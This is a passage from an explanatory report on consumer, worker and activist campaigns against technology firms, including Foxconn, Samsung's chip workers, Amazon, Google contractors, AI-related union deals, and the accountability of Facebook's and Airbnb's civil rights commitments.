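Giving data to a rival can work better for the same reason. Suppose the rival starts with 1 per cent as much data as the leading company, and a tenth of the leader's users send it copies of theirs. The rival then has 11 per cent as much, and has closed just over half of the gap in quality. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) found an even larger effect in some simulations. When 20 per cent of users contributed data to a small competitor, it got 80 per cent of the way to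 the larger company's best performance.

Users could also coordinate changes to their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2023) simulated groups doing this, including in tests on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing site. Even very small groups could steer what the system learned. A real company might notice the pattern and filter it out, and misleading data could make the service worse for people outside the protest.

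These results come from simulations, and a chatbot is a harder target than a film recommender. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of text from sources other than its users, and deleting an account does not remove what a finished model has learned from that user's conversations. ChatGPT's users can switch off training on their chats in the settings and keep using the service. They would therefore give up almost nothing by joining a data strike, but OpenAI would keep collecting their subscription fees while it waited for them to lose interest.

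## Campaigns for contractors, factory workers and warehouse staff

Consumers can stop using OpenAI's products, but they can't boycott Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles most iPhones, because it sells them almost nothing under its own name. A campaign for Foxconn's workers therefore has to target Apple. Apple can reply that the workers are not its employees, since Foxconn hires them, sets their shifts and pays their wages.

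Campaigners therefore need to show that the well-known firm sets the terms. Drawing on interviews with 14 managers and 43 workers at Foxconn, Selden, Chan and Pun (2013) found in *The politics of global production* that Apple dictated prices and delivery dates and had kept its own engineering managers in the factories since 2007. A senior Foxconn executive explained how this led to overtime. If a client wanted 20 per cent more output for a product launch, a company with a million workers could hire 200,000 people at once or make its existing staff work longer.

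Apple could also afford higher labour costs more easily than Foxconn. Selden and colleagues cite an estimate that labour in China made up about $10 of an iPhone's $549 price, while Apple captured 58.5 per cent of the value, or about $321. Doubling the labour cost would have taken roughly 3 per cent of Apple's share. Foxconn could not easily have paid for the increase, because its operating margin had fallen to 1.5 per cent by late 2012, when Apple's had recently peaked at 39.3 per cent.

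Naming the brand shows customers and journalists where to direct their complaints, and a petition shows how many of them care. An inspection can quantify what workers report, though the company often pays the inspector. Unions bring money, lawyers and members who stay involved after press coverage ends. Compensation claims put individual illnesses before a court or an insurer, and even a bill with no chance of passing can embarrass a company. All of these tactics carry a risk for workers at a supplier, because the brand can take its business elsewhere. A Foxconn manager told Selden and colleagues that Apple moved some orders to a rival, Pegatron, after the deaths at Foxconn in 2010.

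### Apple and Foxconn

Eighteen Foxconn workers in China attempted suicide in 2010, and fourteen died, according to Chan and Selden. All were rural migrants aged 17 to 25. Foxconn had around a million employees, so its suicide rate was about 1.4 per 100,000, below most estimates of the national rate. Some commentators concluded that the factories were not at fault. Chan (2022) argues in *The Foxconn Suicide Express* that the national rate is the wrong comparison. Elderly people account for more than 40 per cent of Chinese suicides, and 88 per cent of suicides among young people happen in the countryside. A cluster of suicides among young city workers at one company is therefore unusual, although the numbers alone can't show what caused it.

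In June 2010 Foxconn responded to the deaths by announcing two increases that would take basic pay from about 900 yuan ($130) a month to 2,000 yuan. It planned to charge its clients for part of the cost, according to Associated Press' *Foxconn to hike prices to cover China pay increase* (2010). A labour shortage was probably also a reason for the increases, as 6abc's *Foxconn raises worker pay by 30 pct after suicides* (2010) reported that the shortage had led Foxconn to consider a rise for months.

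#### The petitions

Apple faced much more public pressure in 2012. On 6 January the American radio programme *This American Life* broadcast a monologue by Mike Daisey, a performer who had visited Foxconn. ABC News' *Apple Targeted in DC Rally Over Ethical Manufacturing* (2012) reported that a listener, Mark Shields, started a petition for better conditions, and that in February protesters took about 250,000 signatures to Apple stores, with events in six cities.

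In March the programme retracted the story. In a statement published by KQED, it said Daisey had invented some of the people he described, including workers poisoned by the solvent n-hexane. Such a poisoning had happened at an Apple supplier, but nearly a thousand miles from the factory he visited. By then *The New York Times* had published its own investigation and inspectors had been inside the factories, so the campaign did not rest on Daisey's account alone.

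The petition probably gets too much credit for those inspections. The Next Web reported that Apple had joined the Fair Labor Association (FLA), a monitoring body, on 13 January, a week after the broadcast and about four weeks before the signatures arrived. The petition may have hurried the inspection, which began on 13 February, but Apple had already agreed to let the FLA examine its suppliers. The Conversation also doubted that 250,000 signatures meant much to a company that had sold more than 100 million iPhones and iPads. It added that Apple was profitable enough to give campaigners some of what they wanted.

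#### What the inspectors found

The Fair Labor Association examined three factories and surveyed more than 35,000 of the 288,800 people on their Apple production lines, according to its *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report*. Chinese law allows a 40-hour week plus 36 hours of overtime a month, or about 49 hours a week. In busy periods the average week at Foxconn exceeded 60 hours, and some people worked seven days in a row. Inspectors found no child or forced labour, and wages were above the legal minimum. Yet 64.3 per cent of workers said their pay did not cover their basic needs, according to passages of the report in Gizmodo's *Overworked and In Danger*.

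A third of the workers wanted longer hours so that they could earn more, which shows why campaigners had to treat hours and pay as one demand. If a factory pays time and a half beyond 40 hours a week, someone who works 60 hours earns 70 hours' normal pay (40 + 20 × 1.5). At the legal limit of 49 hours, the same person earns 53.5 hours' pay, or 24 per cent less. The hourly rate would have to rise by 31 per cent to keep the weekly wage unchanged.

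Apple and Foxconn promised to meet the legal limit on working hours by July 2013 and to protect workers' incomes as hours fell. They also promised back pay, because Foxconn had counted some overtime in half-hour blocks, so that 29 extra minutes earned nothing and 58 minutes earned half an hour's pay.

#### A score of 98.9 per cent

In August 2012 the FLA reported that Foxconn had completed every improvement due by then. *Polishing Apple*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close ties to unions, disputed this. Foxconn had shortened the unpaid block from 30 minutes to 15 instead of abolishing it. At one factory it got full credit for promising that the 32-member union committee would include at least three workers instead of two. The FLA also confirmed that there would be no back pay, partly because Foxconn had kept no record of the time workers spent in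 unpaid meetings. This excuse let Foxconn benefit from its own poor records, and the company could have estimated the sums from workers' testimony.

The FLA had carried out that check in June and early July, before iPhone 5 production peaked. In September, SACOM, a Hong Kong research group, found that people on some iPhone lines at another Foxconn site, in Zhengzhou, were working 100 hours of overtime a month. Workers there went on strike in October over new quality rules for the phone. The strike stopped dozens of production lines, according to Selden and colleagues, but did not win the workers the rest from work that they wanted.

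After its last visit, in late 2013, the FLA judged 98.9 per cent of the planned improvements complete. Its own figures showed that an average of 67 per cent of workers at the Longhua factory exceeded the legal limit on working hours between March and October. At Chengdu, nearly everyone stayed within the limit until June, but about 80 per cent exceeded it from July to October. The Economic Policy Institute's *Apple Fails to Deliver on Key Labor Rights Promises* attributes the high score to the FLA's method, which gave every item the same weight, so that a small procedural change counted as much as obeying the overtime law, and left out the promises on pay.

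Apple had said that the FLA's assessments would cover factories assembling more than 90 per cent of its products, but the FLA reported on only these three, which employed fewer than a fifth of the workers at Apple's suppliers. The FLA did find that Foxconn was largely keeping to 60 hours a week, according to a copy of its statement published by Evertiq. The critics also accepted that hours had fallen and safety had improved.

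The campaigns' longer-term record is poor. In 2019 the campaign group China Labor Watch reported that temporary agency workers made up about half of Foxconn's Zhengzhou workforce, although the legal limit is 10 per cent. Apple confirmed that the share was too high, according to Fortune (2019). China Labor Watch (2025) investigated the site again and found that agency workers were still more than half of the workforce and that most people worked 60 to 75 hours a week. These findings come from a campaign group, but they match the earlier pattern. Hours rise when Apple launches a phone, and no agreement has changed how Apple schedules its launches.

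### Samsung's chip workers

Campaigners against Samsung had to prove that work in its chip factories had made people ill. They did not need to prove who was in charge, because Samsung employed most of the workers directly. Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked on a Samsung chip line, died of leukaemia in 2007 at 22. Her father, Hwang Sang-gi, helped found Supporters for the Health and Rights of People in the Semiconductor Industry (SHARPS). The victims wanted compensation, an apology and measures to prevent more illness, according to Aju Daily.

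#### The dispute over cause

Leukaemia is rare, has many possible causes and may appear years after someone has left a job. Chip factories also often changed their chemicals and equipment, so researchers could seldom reconstruct what a worker had been exposed to. An early government study of Korean chip companies found no excess of leukaemia. But in 2011 a Seoul court accepted Hwang Yu-mi's illness as work-related, which entitled her family to state compensation. The court had to decide a single case on the available evidence and did not require what epidemiologists wanted, a pattern too strong to be chance.

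Later research did not settle the matter. *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk*, a 2022 review that combined earlier studies, found no significant link between chip work and cancer, but warned that many of those studies had compared chip workers with unsuitable groups. Factory workers are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, so comparing the two can hide a real danger.

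In *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers*, Lee, Cho and Shin (2023) followed 65,782 workers at one unnamed chip company and compared the deaths in each job group with the number expected from national rates for people of the same age and sex. Among women who operated the production equipment, eight died of leukaemia against an expected 2.7, a ratio of 2.92 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 5.76). The excess was among women who had started before 2005. Other groups of workers showed no significant excess, so a study that pooled all the workers could easily have missed the excess among these women.

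Eight deaths is a small number, and the study had no measurements of the chemicals each woman handled. It supports the campaigners' suspicion better than earlier evidence did, but it was published five years after Samsung settled.

#### The sit-in and the settlement

A mediation committee led by a retired supreme court judge began work in 2014. The next year Samsung left the talks and set up its own compensation scheme, which did not cover lung disease. In October 2015 SHARPS began a sit-in outside the company's offices in Seoul. Three months later, Samsung (2016) announced an agreement on workplace safety and described the negotiations as fully concluded. The agreement dealt with prevention, and SHARPS continued the sit-in because it still wanted an apology and better compensation.

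The sit-in lasted 1,023 days and ended in July 2018, when both sides agreed in advance to accept whatever terms the committee set. This spared Samsung from conceding each point to its critics and kept either side from walking out again over the details.

According to GoodElectronics, an international network of campaign groups, anyone who had worked for at least a year in the chip and display plants of Samsung or its contractors since May 1984 could claim for a listed disease. The scheme runs until October 2028 and pays up to 150 million won, then about $133,000. An independent body would handle the claims, and Samsung would also put 50 billion won ($44 million) into safety in the electronics industry. The committee had lowered the maximum payment so that the scheme could cover more people and more illnesses.

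Under the settlement the two sides signed in November 2018, claimants no longer had to prove what had caused their cancer, and Samsung did not have to admit that its factories had caused it. At the signing, Kim Ki-nam, a Samsung chief executive, apologised and said the company "did not fully and completely manage potential health risks", according to ISHN.

Money can't have been the main obstacle. SHARPS had counted 320 victims by June 2018, 118 of them dead, according to eeNews Europe. Paying all 320 the maximum would have cost 48 billion won, less than a thousandth of Samsung's operating profit that year. The company may have worried more about claims from people not yet counted, and about what an apology would imply. Both fears fall under K, the cost of inviting further demands, which a fixed list of diseases with a maximum payment made easier to predict.

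### Amazon's pay and its warehouses

On 2 October 2018 Amazon announced a minimum wage of $15 an hour for all its American staff from 1 November. The rise covered 250,000 employees and more than 100,000 seasonal workers, according to Snopes (2018). Walmart was paying at least $11, and Target did not plan to reach $15 until 2020.

Campaigners could easily look up Amazon's wages, and The Counter's *After New Food Economy investigation, Amazon raises its minimum wage* (2018) cited the outlet's earlier reporting that some of the company's workers relied on food stamps, a government benefit for people on low incomes. Senator Bernie Sanders contrasted these workers' circumstances with the wealth of Jeff Bezos, then the richest person in the world. In September 2018 he introduced the Stop Bad Employers by Zeroing Out Subsidies Act, or Stop BEZOS Act, which would have made large employers repay the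 cost of benefits their workers received.

The bill had almost no chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Critics also said it would have bad side effects and might lead employers to avoid hiring people likely to claim benefits. The American Prospect reported the view that Sanders meant the bill to put pressure on companies rather than to serve as a workable policy. If so, the pressure worked. Bezos said, "We listened to our critics", in a statement quoted by The Globe Post, and Sanders publicly congratulated him.

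Amazon had business reasons as well. American unemployment was very low, and the company was about to recruit for the holiday season. Its median pay was already around $14 an hour, according to Fortune (2018), so many workers needed only a small rise. An extra dollar an hour for 250,000 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $500 million, which Amazon could afford. The company recovered some of the money by ending share awards and monthly bonuses for hourly staff. It had to adjust the plan after longer-serving workers complained that they might lose out.

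Amazon then began lobbying for a $15 federal minimum wage, which would help low-paid workers elsewhere and also raise costs for rivals that paid less. The concession lasted, and three years later Amazon put its average starting wage at $18. Competition for workers probably did more than the campaign to keep that wage rising.

#### Injuries

The campaign over warehouse injuries has gone on much longer and won less. American employers must report injuries to the federal safety regulator, and the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, uses those reports to compare companies. For 2021 it calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.3 at other companies' warehouses. It counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or lighter duties. Campaigners blame the speed at which Amazon expects people to work.

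Amazon replied that it had trained many new people during the pandemic and that its overall injury rate had fallen by 13 per cent since 2019. Both sides' figures can be right, because Amazon's rate could have fallen and still be twice as high as other employers'.

In May 2022 a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of Amazon's warehouse conditions won 44 per cent of the vote, more than the proposal for a Rekognition study ever received. Support fell to about 35 per cent the next year. In December 2024 a Senate committee led by Sanders reported that Amazon's researchers had linked the pace of work to injuries and that managers had rejected changes that might slow deliveries. Amazon said a later internal review had found the research invalid. In the same month as the Senate report, Amazon also settled a group of federal cases by agreeing to nationwide measures against strain injuries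 and a penalty of $145,000.

A wage rise has a known cost and doesn't change how the warehouse runs. A demand for slower work would probably cost Amazon far more to meet, because it would affect delivery speed, which is much of what the company sells. California has instead addressed the problem through legislation, which since 2022 has required warehouse operators to tell workers their quotas and banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks.

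### Google's contract staff

In 2019 Google had an estimated 121,000 temporary and contract workers worldwide and 102,000 full-time employees. Contractors worked in its cafés, moderated videos and wrote code, often beside employees with much better benefits. More than 900 employees signed a letter supporting temporary workers on Google Assistant whose contracts Google had cut short, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google will require temp workers receive $15 minimum wage & parental leave*.

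On 2 April 2019 Google announced minimum standards for companies that supplied it with staff in the United States. These suppliers had to pay at least $15 an hour by January 2020 and, by January 2022, provide benefits including health insurance, sick leave and 12 weeks of paid parental leave. The rules did not cover self-employed contractors. In remarks republished by Portside, a spokeswoman said Google would have to keep auditing suppliers "through perpetuity".

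In 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union published the results of a survey that its members had emailed to nearly 26,000 of Google's American contract workers. According to the survey, thousands did not get the benefits promised under Google's standards for suppliers. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common the problem was, but it suggests that Google's audits had missed some suppliers. Google dropped the standards in April 2024, after five years.

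Google dropped the standards because American labour law can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. If a client controls the pay or working conditions of a supplier's staff, it may have to bargain with their union. In January 2024 the federal labour board ordered Google to bargain with contract workers at YouTube Music, who had voted 41 to 0 to join the union (Shepherd, *Google Unlawfully Refused to Recognize Union, NLRB Finds*, 2024). Google said dropping the standards would help it comply with changing rules on contract labour. Reuters noted in *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers and staffing firms* (2024) that this could also let Google avoid bargaining with unions.

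The campaign had won a concession that Google had a legal reason to withdraw, because setting minimum pay for its suppliers' workers gave the union evidence that Google was their employer. Campaigners can't easily avoid this problem, since they have to show that a brand controls working conditions before they can hold it responsible for them. A contract that lets workers or their union enforce the standard would be safer than a policy the brand can cancel.

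The legal dispute continued after the policy was dropped. Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024) reported that in November 2024 the board ruled two to one that Google was also a joint employer of a group of Accenture staff. But a legal victory is of little use to workers whose jobs disappear, as the YouTube Music workers' jobs had early that year when their supplier's contract ended.

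### What the companies could afford

| Campaign | Evidence of harm | Cost of what campaigners asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Foxconn | Hours records and a large survey | Small for pay, high if launches slip | Pay rose, but illegal overtime returned |
| Samsung | Individual illnesses, with the cause in dispute | Small payments, but an unknown number of claims | Compensation scheme to 2028 |
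| Amazon pay | Published wages | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Granted, and wages kept rising |
| Amazon injuries | Reports to the safety regulator | Possibly slower deliveries | Some safety measures, no general slowdown |
| Google contractors | Gaps in pay and benefits | Higher supplier prices, then a duty to bargain | Granted in 2019, withdrawn in 2024 |

The companies gave way more readily when they could meet a demand with money and without changing how they operated. The strength of the evidence doesn't explain the results, since Samsung's critics had the weakest proof and got a lasting settlement, while Foxconn's illegal hours continued even though they appear in the inspectors' own figures. Nor does the expense, since Amazon's wage rise was probably the most expensive concession in the table. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that campaigns for slower work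 or shorter hours are harder to win than campaigns for higher pay.

### Job loss from AI

People who lose work to AI have trouble proving it, since employers rarely have to say why they are cutting jobs. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may keep quiet about AI to avoid criticism. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers reporting mass layoffs to say whether automation contributed to them.

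Unions have mostly made demands that don't depend on settling the cause, such as notice before a company introduces AI, a right to negotiate over its effects, retraining, and consent before a company copies someone's voice or likeness. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, which had already filed shareholder proposals on AI, published a programme calling for stronger bargaining rights, training designed with workers, and a role for them in developing the technology. Notice would cost employers the least of these demands. A ban on replacing people would cost them the most, because it would remove the savings that may have led them to buy the software.

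#### Microsoft's agreements

Some of the clearest gains have come at Microsoft's video game studios. In June 2022 Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), promising not to oppose a union drive at the games company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft needed regulators to approve its $69 billion purchase of Activision at the time, and the union supported the deal after the agreement was signed. Few campaigners can offer a company such valuable support in return.

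Microsoft took a similar approach at ZeniMax, a games company it already owned, where it recognised a union of quality assurance testers in 2023. That December, ZeniMax and the union reached a tentative agreement that the company would use AI to support workers without harming them, tell the union when AI might affect their work, and negotiate over the effects if the union asked. A separate deal covered 77 contract workers. According to the Communications Workers of America, 23 would get permanent jobs and 54 would become temporary employees of ZeniMax, which gave them a direct employer to bargain with.

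The ZeniMax testers ratified their first full contract in June 2025, with pay rises and protections on AI, as Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025) reported. Workers at Raven Software ratified a contract that August. A third contract, for more than 60 testers at Blizzard, also has rules on the use of AI, according to CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*. Thousands of Microsoft's game workers have now joined the union, but most of the company's staff have no union contract.

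A right to notice and negotiation lets workers argue for retraining or a slower change, but not refuse the change. A company's neutrality towards unions doesn't protect jobs either. In July 2025, Microsoft announced about 9,000 layoffs, some of them in its games business, less than two weeks after its ZeniMax statement.

#### Performers and chipmakers

Video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won limits on digital replicas by striking. They stopped work for major game companies in July 2024 and stayed out for almost eleven months. Their 2025 contract requires a company to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so they can prevent companies from using the replicas to continue production.

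Samsung's workers have used the AI boom to ask for more money. Demand for memory chips had raised profits across the industry, and its rival SK Hynix was giving 10 per cent of its annual operating profit to staff as bonuses. Membership of a Samsung union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). After mediation failed, the union called a general strike, and Samsung reached a wage deal at the last minute. The chip workers had much more bargaining power than testers whose work AI can do, because they could disrupt production that AI had made more valuable.

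## Reaching an agreement and checking that it is kept

Most of the promises that campaigns win are harder to check than a wage deal, which Samsung's workers can compare with their payslips. A company under pressure may grant the demand, as Amazon did with its $15 wage, or only part of it, as Microsoft did when it cut some services to one Israeli unit. But it can often avoid making a promise. It may wait, as Facebook did during the advertisers' boycott, or fire the protesters, as Google did after the Nimbus sit-ins. It may also publicize its good works on another subject, or set up a committee, without giving the campaigners anything they asked for.

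### Good works and committees

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested whether companies advertise their good works to counter a boycott. For 221 boycotts of listed companies between 1990 and 2005, they counted the company's press releases about charity, disaster relief, environmental programmes and similar activities in the six months before and after the boycott's announcement. They compared each company with one of similar size and reputation that had not faced a boycott.

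The boycotted companies' average rose 39 per cent, from 2.42 good-works releases to 3.37, while the comparison group's fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. None of the releases that followed a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King suggest that a direct reply would draw attention to the accusation and make it look more credible. Each further newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of good-works releases by about 12 per cent. But the later releases didn't announce bigger donations or more partnerships with other organisations than the earlier ones.

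A burst of good news therefore suggests that managers have noticed the campaign, but says little about whether they will concede.

Committees and reports are more useful than they look. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and recorded when each first published a social responsibility report or made a board committee responsible for social issues. Companies that had faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to do either. Over the period, the share with a committee rose from about 13 to 28 per cent, and the share publishing a report from almost nothing to about 26 per cent, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

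To see whether these companies then became more open to activists, the researchers looked at how they handled shareholder proposals on social issues. Let P be the number of proposals in a year that the company settled with the sponsor, N the number it tried to keep off the ballot, and V the total it received. If P is larger than N, the company's score for the year is

(P² − PN) ÷ V².

If N is larger, the score is (PN − N²) ÷ V², and if P and N are equal, it is zero. The scale runs from −1, for a company that fights every proposal, to 1, for a company that settles every one. A company that receives ten proposals, settles four, fights one and lets shareholders vote on the rest scores 0.12.

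The researchers matched 121 cases in which a company adopted a report or committee with similar companies that had not. The adopters became more receptive than their matches, and the difference was still there four years later. King attributes this to the expert staff that a long report on social issues requires, some of them former activists, who then argue for the cause inside the company. Nike, for example, spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests at universities, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999, then set up a board committee and published its first report in 2001. By 2015 it had conceded all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had filed in twenty years.

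Two details make the result less encouraging. The matched companies became less receptive over the same period, so part of the difference comes from their change rather than from adopters becoming more receptive. Adopters also did not improve relative to their matches in an outside agency's ratings of social performance. McDonnell and colleagues leave open whether the committees and reports improved conduct. A committee may help the next campaign, but campaigners shouldn't accept one in place of what they asked for.

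### After a partial concession

When a company grants part of a demand, campaigners have to decide whether to praise it or keep attacking. Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for cage-free eggs, argued in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that attacking a company for an inadequate step teaches it not to take such steps. He was worried about a campaign that had criticized AI companies' safety policies and run advertisements quoting the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. Johnston thought it was good that the leaders spoke openly and that the companies published policies, even weak ones. If campaigners used those statements and policies against the companies, he expected them to share less.

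Johnston's model was Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising better treatment of chickens, although he thought there was probably still abuse in its supply chain. The praise showed Popeyes' competitors that moving first would be rewarded.

One critic answered that, in the campaigners' view, the AI companies had done nothing to deserve a reward. The companies were building systems that they themselves thought might be catastrophic, and the public ought to know that their conduct didn't match their beliefs. Another critic wanted some groups to praise the companies more while others put more pressure on them. This critic pointed to animal rights and climate campaigns, where extreme groups seem to have made moderate ones easier to accept, which researchers call the radical flank effect.

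Johnston replied that extreme action on an issue may make modest reforms more acceptable, but that attacking a particular reform doesn't make it more likely. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the belief that the change was meaningless, despite evidence that it nearly halved the time hens spend suffering. The second critic then withdrew the objection.

Neither side had a direct test, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Baron and Diermeier's model supports Johnston, because a company that expects new demands whatever it does has less reason to grant the current one. But RAN doubted that companies valued its praise, so ending the pressure is probably worth more to them. McDonnell and colleagues found that repeated challenges led companies to adopt structures that later made them more open, which counts against the idea that pressure only makes companies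 more resistant. However, activists also challenged the most resistant companies in the sample most often. McDonnell and colleagues also raise the possibility that some companies opened up, attracted many proposals and then closed again.

Critics kept attacking Polaroid's partial concession of 1971, but the company did not take it back. The case supports continuing to watch a company more than continuing to denounce it, because a delivery note eventually had more effect than the boycott.

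Campaigners probably do best to acknowledge exactly what the company has done, drop that point, and keep pressing for the rest. They should also say in advance what would end the campaign. Dividing the work between a friendly group and a hostile one can help, but only if the hostile group attacks the reform's gaps, not the reform itself.

### What a checkable agreement contains

A promise is easiest to check if it specifies its scope, a date, a measure, an outside checker, what the company will publish, and a consequence for failure. Facebook and Airbnb both brought in Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive, to examine discrimination on their services. Their cases show what happens when some of these parts are missing.

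#### Facebook's civil rights audit

Civil rights groups and members of Congress had urged Facebook to let somebody examine its effect on civil rights, and Murphy began the audit in May 2018. She and lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax consulted more than 100 organisations and published three reports. The audit covered voting, hate speech, advertising, algorithms, privacy and hiring, but only for the main Facebook app in the United States. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reports that the company had not initially agreed to publish anything, and that its top managers became involved only after pressure from advocates.

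The clearest improvement was in advertising. In March 2019 Facebook settled several civil rights cases by agreeing that people advertising housing, jobs or credit in the United States could no longer choose their audience by age, gender or postcode. The auditors found that Facebook had kept this promise and gone further. The promise was narrow and made in a legal settlement rather than voluntarily, and anyone could test it by trying to place an advertisement.

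Other promises left more to the company's discretion. Facebook agreed to add questions about civil rights to some of its reviews of new products, but only one of those reviews was compulsory. The auditors wanted all of them to be compulsory and able to stop a launch. They also wanted civil rights specialists to run them, because people whose job is to launch a product have little reason to find problems with it.

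Facebook had also broadened its rules against discouraging people from voting. But in May 2020 it left up posts by President Trump about postal ballots that the auditors thought clearly broke those rules. Facebook disagreed. It generally treated politicians' speech as newsworthy, and Mark Zuckerberg had made free expression a governing principle of the platform. Facebook itself had written the rules, interpreted them and heard the objections. The Los Angeles Times (2020) noted that the audit's recommendations were not binding and that no formal system held the company to them.

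#### Airbnb's booking gap

Discrimination on Airbnb was easier to measure. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent hosts booking requests from invented guests who differed only in their names. Hosts were 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than those with distinctively white ones.

After Murphy's review in 2016, Airbnb promised to find somewhere to stay for any guest who reported discrimination. The Spokesman-Review reports that the company also expanded Instant Book, which confirms a booking without the host's approval. Edelman and other critics wanted Airbnb to hide guests' photographs too. Airbnb refused, arguing that hosts and guests form a relationship and that guests should not have to "hide behind curtains of anonymity", as Fortune (2016) reported. The critics thought the service was more like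 a hotel or a landlord, especially when the host was away.

In 2018 Airbnb changed its mind and began showing hosts a guest's photograph only after they had accepted the booking. Airbnb later calculated that this had closed about a fifth of the gap in booking success between Black and white guests. The critics were right that photographs mattered, but most of the gap remained. A guest's name can also suggest race, as the experiment had shown.

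Airbnb could make that calculation because of Project Lighthouse, a system it launched in 2020 after negotiations with Color of Change. Fortune (2022) explains that the system estimates how others would perceive a guest's race from the guest's first name and photograph. It then calculates how often each group's reservations go through. The figures for 2021 came from a random sample of 750,000 requests.

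| Guests perceived as | Successful bookings, 2021 | Successful bookings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) correctly says that the gap between Black and white guests' booking success rates was nearly cut in half. The relative difference in their failure rates shrank less. In 2021, 8.6 per cent of Black guests' bookings failed, compared with 5.9 per cent of white guests', so a Black guest's booking was 46 per cent more likely to fail. By 2023 the rates were 5.2 and 3.8 per cent, and a Black guest's booking was still 37 per cent more likely to fail. Most of the gain came from changes that helped everybody, such as letting more people use Instant Book and reminding hosts to answer requests.

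The overall rate also doesn't show how often guests succeed when a host has to decide, because most reservations go through Instant Book. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of each group's booking attempts use Instant Book and always succeed. An overall gap of 2.7 points would then mean a gap of 9 points among the requests that hosts judge (2.7 ÷ 0.3).

Outsiders also cannot check the figures. Airbnb first gave the 2021 success rate for Latino guests as 94.4 per cent, but gave it as 93.4 per cent in its 2024 update. Fortune also reported 93.4 per cent in 2022, so the higher figure was probably a mistake. An independent checker with access to the data could have quickly confirmed which figure was right.

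Even so, Airbnb published an embarrassing number, made changes and then published the number again. Rashad Robinson of Color of Change, who had helped lead the Facebook boycott, publicly praised Airbnb in 2022, and the company kept improving afterwards. This one case shows that praise does not always make a company complacent.

| Part of the agreement | Facebook, 2018 to 2020 | Airbnb, from 2016 |
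|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many subjects, main app, United States | Discrimination against guests, with bookings measured in the United States |
| Date | Deadlines for some hiring and spending goals | No date for closing the gap |
| Measure | Mostly whether a policy or process existed | Share of bookings that succeed |
| Outside checker | Murphy and a law firm, for two years | Murphy and civil rights groups advise, but Airbnb does the counting |
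| Publication | Three reports | Booking rates for 2021 and 2023 |
| Consequence | None, except under the legal settlement | None |

An agreement with all six parts can still be short. For example, Airbnb might promise that by the end of 2027, the gap between Black and white guests' acceptance rates will be below half a percentage point on requests that a host must approve. A statistician acceptable to both sides would calculate the rates from Airbnb's records, and Airbnb would publish them every March. If Airbnb missed the target, it would hide guests' names until the host had accepted. That consequence doesn't require a court, and it gives Airbnb a reason to meet the target by a method it prefers.

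### Ten years of workforce figures

Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, began pressing Silicon Valley to hire more Black and Latino staff in 1999. At that time 89 per cent of its chairmen and chief executives were white, and the figure had barely changed by 2014, according to *Google steps up efforts for more racial diversity* (2014). In 2014 his Rainbow PUSH Coalition, which had boycotted Toyota, sent delegations to technology firms' annual meetings with a smaller request, that the firms publish the make-up of their workforces. Jackson started with Hewlett-Packard in March, according to *Jesse Jackson targets tech's lack of diversity* (Washington, 2014).

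Intel, Hewlett-Packard, Cisco and Advanced Micro Devices already published such figures, but many firms refused. Facebook and Amazon had turned down a request from CNN in 2011, according to Gazetteer SF. LinkedIn told KQED that it did not release the information, but would not say why.

Google gave way at its shareholder meeting in May 2014 and agreed to release diversity data about its workforce. This took little extra work, because large American employers already had to report their staff by race, sex and type of job to a federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). ABC13's *Google to release diversity data about workforce* points out that employers didn't have to make the form, called the EEO-1, public. Google told PBS NewsHour that it had been working towards disclosure for most of a year and had invited Jackson to the meeting. Google may have both planned the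 disclosure and responded to pressure, since newspapers had been pursuing the figures and it must have expected the question. Facebook published its own figures about a month after Google, and Amazon was among the last large firms to follow.

Google's first figures, published two weeks later, showed that women made up 30 per cent of its staff worldwide, 17 per cent of its technical staff and 21 per cent of its leaders. Fortune (2014) reported that its staff in the United States were 61 per cent white, 30 per cent Asian, 3 per cent Hispanic and 2 per cent Black.

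By 2024, according to Fortune (2025), Google's workforce was 5.7 per cent Black, 7.5 per cent Latino and about one-third women. Women's share of leadership had reached 32.8 per cent. The Black and Latino shares had more than doubled since 2014, though from very low levels. Part of that rise may come from how Google counted people of more than one race, who had their own category in 2014.

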